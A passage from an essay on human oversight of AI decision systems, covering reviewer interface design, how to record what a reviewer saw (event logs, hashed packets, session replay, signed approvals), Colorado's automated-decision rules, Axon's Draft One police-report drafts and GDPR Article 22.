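All these elements depend on reviewers knowing what they are supposed to do. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists who had experience marking student work. The participants received 82 student answers that an AI had already marked and had 20 minutes to oversee its work, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

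Most of them started marking the answers from scratch and comparing their marks with the AI's. They later described this as inefficient and frustrating. One participant blamed the familiar layout, saying that "because of the formatting of the answers, I reverted to old habits".

When the groups designed their own screens, they added ways to sort and filter answers, for example to find students just below the pass mark or marks with low AI confidence. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers because they thought these would encourage people to judge every answer. They kept only a button to finish the whole task.

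The groups did not test whether their designs would help reviewers catch more errors. The habit they wanted to break, marking each answer from scratch, has some value because it produces an independent judgement, which protected families in Allegheny County. The right layout therefore depends on what the deployer has promised. A screen that resembles a pile of exam papers will waste reviewers' time if their job is to look for patterns in the AI's marking. But if each student has been told that a person checked their mark, a screen without a button for each answer makes it easy to skip some.

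### When a display helps

Most of these results fit the rule that a display helps reviewers find errors when it makes checking the output easier than redoing the case and shows evidence that could contradict the output. Verbatim quotations do both. A bare list of search results could contradict the output but leaves most of the work to the reviewer. Explanations are quick to read but rarely contain contrary evidence, and a confidence score contains none. A summary without its documents is the quickest to read but gives the reviewer almost nothing to check it against.

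Allegheny's workers had no quick way to check a score, but they had to assess the call anyway. A deployer can rely on reviewers' own assessments to catch errors if it gives them the records, training and time to decide cases themselves, although the AI will then save them less work.

A later result from Jain and colleagues does not fit the rule. They repeated their experiment with the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The quotations were as easy to check as before and could still contradict the AI just as well, but they no longer improved accuracy significantly. The full display, with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, now made people significantly less accurate than those who worked without help.

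The workers seem more likely to have learned to search thoroughly and find the useful evidence themselves than to have become quicker at the task unaided. The less careful workers may also have dropped out. The rule would still hold if practice had simply made the unaided task quicker, but the timings give little support to this. Workers took less than two and a half minutes per sentence in the first round and averaged more than four and a half in the later one. These averages cover different displays, so they are only a rough guide.

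The rule should therefore also require the display to supply something the reviewer would not have found alone. This becomes harder as fact-checkers with access to the whole web gain experience. But a benefits caseworker, however skilled, cannot find a transcript that sits in a closed archive. A prominent AI verdict may also reduce accuracy more among experienced caseworkers, since more of their own judgements are right. A display that helped new staff in a pilot could be making the same people less accurate a year later, and the deployer won't know unless it tests them again.

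## How can what the reviewer saw be recorded?

Finding out whether a display still helps reviewers after a year, or why a claimant got a wrong decision, requires knowing what was on the screen. Mehrara's lawyers could not find out what was on the officer's screen because IRCC had not kept the spreadsheet or the officer's working notes. An interface record is a stored account of what the decision interface showed a reviewer and what the reviewer did there. Deployers can make one in several ways that differ in what they capture and how much storage they need.

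### Why an ordinary log isn't enough

Case-handling software commonly logs the AI system's input, its output and the reviewer's final choice. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes a careful version for a model that can answer yes, no or "to be decided". The record for each prediction contains an input identifier, the model and its version, the probabilities, the threshold in use and the final label. Recording the threshold is sensible because nobody can tell from a score alone why a case did or didn't go to a person. But these fields cover only the model and the routing, not what the person then saw.

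An investigator who tried to rebuild the screen from such a log might not get the data the reviewer had. The input identifier points to a database entry, and by the time of an appeal someone may have added a document or corrected a date. The layout may have changed too. If the old interface cut documents off after the first page and a developer has since fixed this, the investigator will see page six and wonder how the reviewer missed it. Even with the same data and layout, two reviewers can have different things on their screens. One may have collapsed the panel that holds the transcript, or zoomed in so far that the last column was off the screen.

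*Brain API* (2026), a paper on software that selects and approves actions for AI agents, tests a record by listing six questions that an auditor might ask afterwards and counting how many can be answered from the record alone, without the software or its policies. An auditor could answer all six from the paper's own decision record and two from an ordinary log of accepted and rejected requests. The comparison somewhat favours the new record, since two of the questions concern alternatives that the older kind of software never receives. But a deployer could use the same method for human review, with questions such as what the packet contained, what the screen showed, what the reviewer opened and why they decided as they did.

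An auditor can use a Brain API record to work out which action ranked highest among those that passed the policy, and check that the software chose it. But no one can recompute a reviewer's judgement this way, so the record of a review has to preserve the circumstances in which the reviewer made it.

### Event logs

An event log is a list of actions with times, such as "10:02:11 opened case" and "10:02:40 opened transcript". It is inexpensive and easy to search, and it shows the order in which a reviewer did things, including whether they pressed "approve" before opening any document.

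A log entry such as "Opened transcript" doesn't record what the transcript contained that day or how much of it fitted on the screen. A log also includes only the events that developers thought to record, which tend to be successful actions. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026), which concerns AI agents that check whether websites work for people with disabilities, recommends also keeping failed operations and the point at which the agent stopped. The advice applies equally to people, because without a record of failures, a reviewer who clicked on the transcript three times and got an error message looks the same as one who never tried.

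### A frozen packet and its hash

The system can preserve the content by copying the case packet when the reviewer opens it. The copy should include the AI output itself, because a language model may word its summary differently if someone runs it again.

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has altered the copy since. A cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, makes it possible to check. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the code is normally written as 64 characters, however long the file is. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and there is no known practical way to construct another file with a matching code. The system calculates the hash when it freezes the packet and stores it in the interface record. Anyone with the copy can later calculate the hash again and compare it with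 the recorded one.

If the deployer deletes the packet and keeps only the hash, it can check a copy that the affected person produces, but it can't recover the packet from the hash. The hash also offers little protection if the same administrator can change both the packet and the record, since they could replace the old hash with one that matches the altered packet.

Chaining makes it harder to alter a log unnoticed. Each new entry includes a hash that depends on the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. *PerceptFence* (2026), a system that controls what an AI assistant receives from a shared screen, chains its log with SHA-256. Its check detects changed or reordered entries, but it still passes an empty log or one with the last entries cut off, which the paper lists as a gap. An administrator who deleted everything after Tuesday would leave a log that appeared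 intact. A deployer could close the gap by sending the latest hash to an outside auditor every evening, because a shortened log would no longer end with the hash the auditor holds.

A deployer that never overwrites its documents already has copies of what was in each packet, so the interface record only needs to list which document versions the packet contained, with their hashes.

### Rendering the screen again

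The frozen packet shows what was available to the reviewer, but not how the screen presented it. Developers usually keep every version of their code, so the record can include the interface's version number and settings such as the reviewer's language, access rights and window size. An investigator can then load the packet into the same version of the interface, with the same settings, to see how it was presented.

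This needs almost no storage per case and captures mistakes that nobody knew about at the time, such as a column that cut off long entries. The investigator still needs the event log to know which panels were open.

The difficulty is getting old software to run, since it may depend on a browser, font or outside service that no longer exists. If the deployer rents the interface from a supplier, the supplier may have replaced it without keeping the old version available to customers. *PerceptFence* achieves exactly repeatable runs, but only under strict conditions. It uses no machine learning, network access or third-party code, and it takes its inputs from a fixed set of synthetic examples. A benefits agency's screen would probably meet none of these conditions, so the agency would have to test whether it can restore an old view, preferably before a court asks for one.

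### Screenshots, video and session replay

A screenshot avoids reconstruction because it stores the screen as it appeared, including the colours, the cut-off text and any error messages. But it captures only one moment, so a screenshot taken when the reviewer presses "approve" will miss a letter they read and closed a minute earlier. The system could take one each time the reviewer opens a panel or scrolls, but this would need much more storage. Anyone who wanted to search the text would also have to extract it from the images.

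Video captures the whole sequence and is the easiest record to understand, but it is also the slowest to use. Watching a thousand five-minute reviews at normal speed takes more than 83 hours.

When a web page opens, session replay software saves the structured description of text, boxes and styles that the browser uses to build it. The software then saves every change to the page, along with clicks and scrolling. Playing the changes back in order rebuilds what happened, and the result looks like video. Website owners often use such tools to see where customers get stuck. The text remains searchable, and the files are much smaller than video because nothing needs saving while the page stays still.

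Replay is least reliable for material that the page displays but doesn't contain. For example, a scanned letter in an embedded document viewer may play back as an empty rectangle, and in casework that letter is quite likely to be the primary evidence. Some tools also hide text by default to protect privacy, which would remove what an investigator needs. A deployer would therefore have to combine replay with a frozen packet.

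An auditor may also be unable to get an answer quickly from a replay. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* cites an earlier tool's use of replay as a good precedent for evidence that people can inspect, but leaves open whether a professional could use its own logs to reproduce and assess a finding efficiently.

The table compares the methods for an invented deployer that conducts 250,000 five-minute reviews a year. It assumes 50 logged events per review, a three-megabyte packet, four screenshots and low-quality video.

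| Method | Captures | Misses | Storage per review | Storage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | Actions, order, times | Content and appearance | 10 KB | 2.5 GB |
| Frozen packet with hash | Everything available to the reviewer | Layout, and what the reviewer opened | 3 MB | 750 GB |
| Interface version and settings | Layout, if the old software still runs | Content and actions | 0.2 KB | 50 MB, plus the old software |
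| Screenshots | Exact appearance at chosen moments | Everything in between | 2 MB | 500 GB |
| Video | Exact appearance throughout | Searchable text | 37.5 MB | 9.4 TB |
| Session replay | Page text, layout changes, clicks and scrolling | Often embedded documents and images | 1 MB | 250 GB |

The sizes could easily be several times larger or smaller. A packet with a brain scan might take up hundreds of megabytes, and the frozen copy would then cost more than the video.

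The first three methods together seem the best choice for ordinary casework. They cover content, layout and actions, and take up about three megabytes per review, nearly all of it for the packet. But the rebuilt screen is only an inference about the original. The deployer could test this inference by taking screenshots in one review out of a hundred and checking whether they match the screens rebuilt from the records. On the same assumptions, this would add five gigabytes a year.

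### What you see is what you sign

Designers of digital signatures have dealt with a similar problem. A digital signature is a code that someone calculates from a document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed and whether the document has changed since. But the calculation covers the data in the file, while the signer sees only what the software displays. A contract might contain a clause in white text on a white background, or a price that the software updates each time someone opens the file. The signature would be mathematically valid, but the signer could truthfully say they never agreed to the terms.

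"What you see is what you sign" is the principle that a signature should cover the content as the signer saw it. In February 2025, thieves violated this principle by tampering with the web page on which staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved transfers. The page displayed a routine transfer, but the signatures authorised a transaction that gave the thieves control of a Bybit wallet, from which they stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency.

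A decision interface would apply this principle when the reviewer presses "approve". The system would collect the text of the fields that are visible or that the reviewer has opened, and add the action, the time and the reviewer's identity. It would then hash the whole record and sign it with the reviewer's key. If the AI summary changed in the background between reading and clicking, the version the reviewer read won't match the current one, and the system can reject the click and ask the reviewer to look again.

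The system has to record the text from the reviewer's screen, because the server may send a page with ten panels when the reviewer's browser displays only two. But a tampered page can misreport its own contents, as the Bybit theft shows. A government department may reasonably accept this risk for benefit claims, where a badly designed page is the more likely problem.

Binding an approval to the display also limits it to the fields the reviewer was shown. An ordinary log records the reviewer's name against the whole case, as if they had endorsed everything in the file. If a reviewer approved fifty refusals with one click, a bound signature would cover only fifty rows of codes, and anyone who checked it would see that it covered no medical records.

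### Records for the rest of the process

Even a perfect record of the screen can't explain why the screen was like that. Cobbe and colleagues therefore propose keeping records across the whole process, an approach they call reviewability. They divide the process into four stages:

- Commissioning, when managers define the problem, assess the likely impact and buy the system. Useful records include tenders, design specifications and the reasons for wanting the system at all.
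- Model building, when developers collect and prepare data, then train and test the model. Here the records should include human choices, such as which measurements stood in for things that nobody could measure directly.
- Decision-making, which covers deploying the system, using it and putting its decisions into effect.
- Investigation, which covers audits and the disclosure of records to outsiders.

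The interface record belongs to the "use" step of decision-making. For this step, Cobbe and colleagues list the model's inputs and outputs, what information the system presents to its users, and how it presents it. They consider it essential to record what actually happens, because daily practice often departs from manuals and specifications. A manual might instruct officers to read every document, as Chinook's pop-up more or less does, but that instruction is not evidence that a particular officer did so on a given day.

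They don't recommend recording everything, partly because of the storage required and partly because too much information can overwhelm an investigator. The information should be accurate, proportionate, relevant to the people who have to account for the decision and those they answer to, and comprehensible to whoever will judge it. By these standards, a one-page list of what a reviewer saw may be more useful to a tribunal than an hour of video, provided that the packet it is based on is available for checking.

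Cobbe and colleagues also have a plausible explanation for why records of the reviewer's view might be missing. They use "unwitting opacity" to describe cases where the people who build or use a system don't think to record something, perhaps because they don't realise it matters. An engineer who wants to debug a model has good reason to log its version and threshold, but much less reason to log which panels the reviewer had open.

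The interface record begins when the packet reaches the screen, so it can't show where a missing document went. Decision provenance, which Cobbe and colleagues mention as a way of capturing interactions with other systems, can help by tracing data as it moves from one system to another. For each item, the deployer records where it came from, what each system did to it and where it went next. If a fact is absent from the packet, the trail can show whether it was never in the deployer's files or was lost on the way.

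### What recent designs and rules ask for

The 2026 software designs described above mostly document what software did. *PerceptFence* handles the contents of a screen directly, but its log deliberately records data about its decisions and omits the text on the screen. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any deployer keeps a full record of its reviewers' screens.

Colorado has come closer with its rules on automated decisions. An August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* lists what a deployer must keep when a person reviews a decision at the affected person's request:

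- the reviewer's identity, authority and relevant training
- the times of the review
- the primary evidence available to the reviewer, including anything the affected person supplied
- the reviewer's access to the system's intended use, limitations, inputs and principal factors
- whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output
- a written justification

This goes well beyond recording a name and a click, but "available" evidence includes a linked transcript that the reviewer never saw. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment that the researcher Kerry Thornhill filed in October 2026 on a later draft. Thornhill asked for records, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker actually considered. A screen recording can't quite establish that, although it can rule out anything that never appeared on the screen.

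Colorado adopted its rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026) writes in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that an employer who wants to show that an AI score did not materially influence a hiring decision will need evidence of what else the manager examined and what time and authority they had. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, doubts that many teams could produce this evidence, saying that recruiters tracked how fast they worked but never how they did the work.

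### A lease that wasn't renewed

In one example in the Colorado draft, a property company uses an automated system to decide which low-income tenants may renew their leases. The system considers, among other things, the past two years of rent payments and violations of the rental agreement. It predicts that one tenant is unlikely to pay, and the company declines to renew the lease. The tenant then obtains the data and finds that it lists violations without mentioning that an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them.

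In the draft, the company simply relies on the output. Suppose instead that an employee has to approve each refusal, and that the most serious violation is a water leak. The maintenance department investigated and found that a pipe had burst inside the wall, so the tenant was not at fault. Its letter is in the company's files. An interface record of the employee's review might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
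|---|---|
| Packet | Lease, payment ledger, violations list, AI output. Hash: 4b1e…90c7 |
| Interface version | Lease Review 4.2.1, standard layout, 1920 × 1080 pixels |
| Shown on opening, 10:41:07 | Name and flat number; "Unlikely to pay: do not renew"; "Violations: 3"; "Late payments: 1"; buttons "Approve" and "Override" |
| Opened, 10:41:38 | Violations list: three rows with date, type and description |
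| Opened, 10:42:20 | Third row in full: "Water leak into flat below. Referred for investigation." |
| Opened, 10:42:51 | Principal factors: "violation history, late payment" |
| Never opened | Lease, payment ledger |
| Failed actions | None |
| Action, 10:43:30 | Approve |
| Reason | "Three violations in two years, one of them serious." |
| Signed content | Visible and opened fields, action, time and reviewer. Hash: c07d…5a12 |

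When the tenant complains, an investigator can proceed in this order:

1. Calculate the packet's hash again. It matches, so the stored copy is the one the employee worked from.
2. Search the packet for the maintenance department's finding. It isn't there, so the employee can't have overlooked it on the screen.
3. Load the packet into version 4.2.1. The violations list has no column for the result of an investigation.
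4. Follow the data back with decision provenance. Every night, a program copies the date, type and description of each violation from the incident database. The letter is in the maintenance department's own system, and nothing connects the two.

The company therefore had the finding, but it did not reach the packet. The investigator should ask who specified the nightly copy, which the commissioning records may show. The AI system used the same violations list, so the employee's agreement with the system was not an independent opinion about the leak.

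The third check reveals a second fault, which the first would otherwise have hidden. The interface has nowhere to show the results of investigations. If the company added these results to the packet but didn't change the interface, reviewers still wouldn't see them. The next tenant in this position would lose their home in the same way, even though the company could show that it had fixed the data.

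The record doesn't entirely clear the employee. The words "Referred for investigation" were on the screen for 31 seconds with no result beside them, and a careful reader might have wondered how the investigation ended. But the only buttons were "Approve" and "Override", and the employee would have had to leave the program to ask.

An ordinary log could mislead the investigator. The Colorado Department of Law draft gives people the right to have wrong data corrected, and the company must make the correction in its existing systems. If the tenant uses this right before the investigation starts, the violations list will already include the words "not at fault". An investigator who opened the live file would conclude that the employee had ignored those words. The correction is right for the tenant, but without a frozen copy of the earlier file, it destroys the evidence of what went wrong.

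As in the disability claim, the same approval could have come from a failure at any of the five steps. With a full interface record and decision provenance, an investigator could tell most of these failures apart:

| What the investigator finds | Where the finding was lost |
|---|---|
| No system in the company contains the result of the investigation | The company never recorded it |
| The maintenance system contains it, but the packet does not | Between the files and the packet |
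| The packet contains it, but the rebuilt screen has no place for it | Between the packet and the screen |
| It was in a panel that the employee never opened | Between the screen and the reader |
| The employee opened it, but the typed reason ignores it | In reading or in judgement |

The last row covers two possibilities, because a person can open a letter without taking it in. The records that the draft requires include a list of the evidence available to the reviewer, so they would be enough to identify the first two failures if the company also traced its data. They would not distinguish between the other three, because in each of those the letter was available, the employee approved the refusal and the written justification did not mention the letter.

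## What does such a record prove, and what does keeping it cost?

Suppose the maintenance department's letter about the burst pipe had been in the packet, and the employee had opened it before refusing to renew the lease. A full interface record would show both facts, but not whether the employee read the letter or whether it influenced the decision.

### Displayed, read and relied on

Someone who claims that the employee "saw" the letter could mean that the screen displayed it, that the employee read it, or that the employee relied on it. An investigator needs different evidence for each.

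It is easiest to prove that the text was displayed. A screenshot, or a frozen packet with a rebuilt screen, can establish that the text was on the screen at 10:42. Practical doubts remain, such as whether a colleague was using the employee's login or another window covered the letter.

The usual evidence of reading is dwell time (how long a document stayed open), along with clicks and scrolling. These can disprove a full reading much better than they can prove one. In the disability claim, a six-page transcript would take about ten minutes to read. If the log shows that it was open for 20 seconds, the caseworker can't have read it all, though they may have searched for "walk" and read the right paragraph. If it was open for ten minutes, they may have been reading or on the telephone. Experienced reviewers know where to look and may need less time, so a manager who ranked staff by dwell time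 could penalise the best of them. Eye tracking would give better evidence, but as described earlier, people can look straight at the deciding fact and still miss it.

A reviewer's written reasons are better evidence. If the caseworker's reasons mention the claimant's day in bed, and that detail appears only on page six, somebody has almost certainly read page six. A missing detail doesn't show that the page went unread, because people leave most of what they read out of their reasons. The reasons also lose their value as evidence if the deployer lets a language model draft them, since the model can supply the detail itself.

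A record of one review can rarely establish what the reviewer relied on. The typed reason is the reviewer's own account, which may be sincere but mistaken, so it helps to have something to compare it with. If the system stores a provisional answer before it displays the recommendation, and the caseworker changes "award" to "refuse" ten seconds after seeing it, the recommendation is the obvious explanation. A deployer can also compare many cases. If caseworkers refuse claims just as often when the transcript contradicts the summary as when it supports it, the transcript isn't affecting their decisions, however many of them open it. But this finding applies to the caseworkers as a group and can't show why one of them refused a particular claim.

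### Complete records and true ones

In *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the independent researcher Amadeus Brandes tries to work out what a decision record must contain to be useful to someone who wasn't there. The paper covers decisions that settle a doubtful question by giving something a status, such as "accepted" for a label in a dataset or "released" for an image. A reader should be able to use the record to explain the decision, tell how far anyone may rely on it (which Brandes calls "bounding" the decision), re-derive it or see why nobody can, and challenge it.

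Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. Each is included because, without its answer, a reader would lose at least one of the uses. The table lists the questions and shows how well they could be answered from 25 real records, discussed below.

| Question | Needed to | Full answer | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | 7 | 18 | 0 |
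| Why was the matter unsettled? | Explain, bound | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| What status resulted, where and for how long? | All four | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| What does the status not establish? | Bound | 0 | 5 | 20 |
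| What must stay true for it to hold? | Bound, challenge | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Can anyone re-derive the decision? | Re-derive | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | Challenge | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Brandes then separates four properties that are easy to confuse. Conformance covers what software can check, such as whether the required fields are filled in and the dates are in a possible order. Adequacy means the answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. If the challenge route is given as "contact the responsible reviewer", the field is filled in but the answer doesn't help a tenant. Fidelity means the record accurately describes what happened. Merits concern whether the decision was right.

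A record can be sufficient in Brandes's sense, meaning adequate and true, even if the decision it documents is wrong. In one invented example, a rule flags changes to a clinical trial's main outcome if they came after enrolment began, and a system wrongly flags a change from before the trial started. The record is accurate, so a reader who applies the rule to the dates in it will find the mistake.

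To see how much software can check, Brandes made 164 versions of three invented records, each version containing one defect. The basic check compares a record with a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a record must have. It rejected the 51 versions that lacked a required main field and accepted the other 113. It also accepted a record whose 19 answer fields were all blank. Three further checks caught the remaining defects, but Brandes designed the checks and the defects together, so these numbers don't indicate how many errors the checks would catch in real records.

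The most important result for human review concerns a false record with no defect of form. In the original record, two annotators had outvoted a third, and an AI model's output had matched the minority view. Brandes rewrote the record so that everyone agreed. The false version passed all four checks, and a reader would find nothing odd in it. No check of the record alone can expose such a falsehood, because a true record could have the same form. Exposing it would take a source that the person who made the decision didn't write, such as the annotation platform's log.

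An interface record can be used to check the reasons reviewers give. If a caseworker writes "I considered the full transcript" but the event log shows that nobody opened it, the log contradicts that claim. The caseworker can't edit the log, but an administrator might be able to, which is why the hashes described earlier matter.

The 25 real records come from the European Union. Its Digital Services Act requires an online platform that removes a user's content or restricts an account to give the user a statement of reasons. Platforms also send a version to a public database. Brandes took one statement from each of 25 platforms, and in 18 of them no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. Under a stricter reading that Brandes adopted during the coding, the count was 24. Making a field compulsory ensures only that something is entered in it. One platform had entered "VIDE", French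 for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another explained that its team didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision instead so that it could upload the statement.

The blank row for challenges is weaker evidence against the platforms than it seems. The Act requires them to tell the affected user how to seek redress, but the public database has no field for this information, and Brandes saw only the public versions.

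The evidence has other weaknesses. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, with no independent human coder. The database held more than 4.7 billion statements, and all but two of those graded came from one day. Brandes also wrote the schema and the invented records, and nobody has tested whether readers do better with records that answer the ten questions. The argument about false records is stronger because it depends on logic rather than on the sample.

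### Draft One and the missing draft

AI-drafted police reports are a real case in which the most useful part of the record was missing. Axon, the American maker of Tasers and police body cameras, sells Draft One, an AI tool that turns body-camera audio into a draft report. The officer reviews the draft. The primary evidence is the recording and the officer's memory, and the affected person may be a suspect whom prosecutors charge based partly on the report.

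The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, investigated Axon's Draft One in 2025 using public records and the company's manuals. Officers edited the draft, signed a statement that they had reviewed it, and could then paste it into their report. The draft disappeared when they closed the window, and Axon kept neither the first version nor the later ones. The exportable logs of the tool's use showed only that an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings.

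EFF objected that this made it impossible to tell the officer's words from the AI's. A line such as "the subject made a threatening gesture" might have come from the officer's memory, or the AI might have inferred it from the audio alone. The AI might also have turned a suspect's "yeah", meaning "I'm listening", into an admission. In its review of the year, EFF added that an officer whose testimony contradicted the report could blame the AI, and nobody could easily prove otherwise. A police chief also couldn't find out how often officers corrected drafts. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, couldn't even list the reports officers had written with the tool. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "Draft One".

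Axon's product manager told a roundtable that the drafts disappeared "by design", because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and their attorneys. The manager added that customers needn't worry about extra copies. A colleague compared Draft One to a word processor, arguing that nobody requires an officer to save every version of a report. EFF replied that, unlike a word processor, Draft One writes text that the officer then edits, so the report is not one person's work.

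EFF has the stronger argument. The AI's draft is what the officer certifies having checked, whereas sentences that the officer wrote and then deleted reveal little about whether the officer checked anything. Axon evidently found it informative to compare drafts with submitted reports, since its *FAQ* (2025) describes using a language model to do this to improve the product. The company could keep the resulting summaries for up to seven years, but they had personal details removed, so they would have been of little use to a defendant.

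California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, according to KVPR (2025), a public radio station. The resulting law, California's *Penal Code section 13663*, requires police agencies to do the following when officers use AI to write a report:

- name the AI program in the report and state that someone used AI to write it, fully or in part
- have the officer sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true
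- keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report
- keep an audit trail, for the same period, of who used the AI and which footage it drew on

The law doesn't require agencies to keep the versions between the first draft and the final report. But a defence lawyer can at least compare those two and see what changed. If the threatening gesture appears only in the final report, it didn't come from the AI's first draft.

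Axon has since added an option to keep the first draft. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) states that the option is off by default, so a California department has to turn it on or keep the drafts in some other way. A department can also have stored drafts deleted along with the footage, but Axon warns against this setting for any department that must keep reports longer than footage.

Even the stored draft can mislead readers about who supplied a statement. Before Draft One writes anything, an officer can dictate or type notes, which the tool works into the text. Axon doesn't store these notes, and the log shows only that the officer supplied some. Suppose an officer types "he reached for his waistband", and the sentence appears in the AI's first draft, but nobody says it on the recording. A lawyer who compares the draft with the recording would probably conclude that the AI made it up.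 This could happen even if the department complied with the retention rule and nobody altered the draft.

Draft One also has optional features meant to make officers read the draft. A department can have it insert absurd sentences, including one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which officers must remove before they can submit the report. Removing them is better evidence of reading than a click, because the officer must at least have skimmed the page. But officers can spot the squirrels without checking the report against the recording, so removing them doesn't show that they would catch a wrong street name. Another setting makes officers change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer can meet the threshold without correcting anything, and an officer with an accurate draft has to change it anyway.

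Some police departments don't want these checks. *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025), from the American radio programme Marketplace, cites a Mother Jones investigation that found many departments trying the tool did not disclose that AI had helped write their reports.

### How people respond to being recorded

People may work differently when they know that a system records their work. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems about the records their organisations keep. Of these, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 considered the changes positive. One said that employees "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant".

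Unwelcome effects were also common. Twenty-three respondents reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping, and 47 per cent said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. Some described colleagues who became depressed or less active, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling".

The survey contains little direct evidence that people falsify records, though it is sometimes cited for this. Brandes writes that some respondents described colleagues adjusting the timing of records or falsifying them, but Chappidi and colleagues list these mostly as things that people *may* do. The clearest report of manipulation came from one respondent, who had seen people make mass changes to information to meet their performance targets and reverse them after the audit. That is serious, but one account can't show how common the practice is. The respondents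 came from an online panel, most had no more than five years' experience, and the questions covered algorithmic systems of every kind, so the percentages don't carry over to caseworkers who review AI outputs.

Chappidi and colleagues call the wider process "accountability capture", meaning that an organisation reshapes its work to produce the records that others demand. In their example, when companies began counting how often employees tapped their cards at the office door, some employees tapped in, had a coffee and went home. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours. A deployer that required reviewers to keep each transcript open for 60 seconds could likewise expect them to open it and wait.

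### Whether the costs are worth it

The cost of storage is the weakest objection to keeping interface records. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, each year's 750 gigabytes of packets in the previous section's example would cost $15 a month to store. Staff time costs far more. If reviewers spend 30 seconds typing a reason in each of the 250,000 reviews, the deployer pays for more than 2,000 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. The deployer also needs people to secure the records and answer requests for them.

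Surveillance is a stronger objection. A complete replay of a reviewer's working day shows every pause and mistake, and a manager who can browse it will be tempted to use it for performance targets. Some scrutiny of reviewers is justified, because people can lose a home or an income through their decisions. The record can also protect reviewers, as it did the employee in the original lease example, who never received the letter. To keep that benefit, the deployer should open a record only to investigate a particular case or a random sample, log who looks at it, and let reviewers see their own. Chappidi and colleagues suggest formal policies against using such records for worker surveillance. A policy is easier to break than a technical limit on access, so having both would be sensible.

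Extra copies endanger the affected person too. A frozen packet from an asylum claim may contain an account of torture, and each copy could leak. The deployer can avoid some of the copying by pointing to stored document versions, as described earlier, and can give the record the same access limits as the case file. But deleting too much can hinder later checks. Chappidi and colleagues cite a police face recognition system that deleted the images of people it did not recognise, to protect their privacy, which made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

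Keeping records for a short time reduces the risk of leaks and surveillance, but they have to last longer than the period in which people can object. Nick van Terheyden's health insurance claim reached an outside reviewer seven months after his blood test. By then, a record kept for only 90 days would probably have been deleted. A reasonable rule would be to keep each record until the deadline for a challenge has passed, and longer if someone brings one. For criminal cases this may mean many years, which is a good reason for California to keep the draft as long as the report.

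Sampling has a similar limit. If the deployer keeps a full session replay for one review in a hundred, it will have 2,500 a year, enough to discover that reviewers rarely open the transcript. But if a claimant is wrongly refused, there is a 99 per cent chance that no replay of the review exists. The deployer should therefore sample only with the more intrusive methods and still keep the basic record of every case.

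None of this stops reviewers from acting just to make the record look good. Deployers can reduce the incentive by not setting targets for dwell time or clicks. They can also test whether reviewers are checking carefully by occasionally sending them an invented case in which the summary contradicts the transcript on an important point. A reviewer can't pass this test just by leaving the transcript open for a minute. But the test cases have to look real, and reviewing them delays real claims, so a deployer can't use many. Reviewers who suspect a test may also take more care than usual, in which case the results will show what they can catch but overstate what they usually catch.

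## When does the law count a person's check as human review?

A caseworker might open the transcript, scroll for a few seconds and approve the AI's refusal of a claim. If the law counts this as human review, the decision can fall outside the rules on automated decisions, which benefits the deployer. The affected person may also have a right to have someone look at the decision again afterwards, but that right gives little protection if an equally quick check satisfies it.

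### "Solely" automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

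Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. A person who routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities thus rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which a single click by a caseworker would put a refusal outside Article 22 and the claimant would lose both the protection and the right to human intervention.

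In one version of the disability claim, the caseworker had the authority and the competence, but the crucial sentence was in an archived transcript that was not in the packet. The guidelines don't specify whether "all the relevant data" means all the relevant data in the packet or in the deployer's files. The second reading is surely better, because under the first a deployer could make its reviews easier to pass by putting less in the packet.

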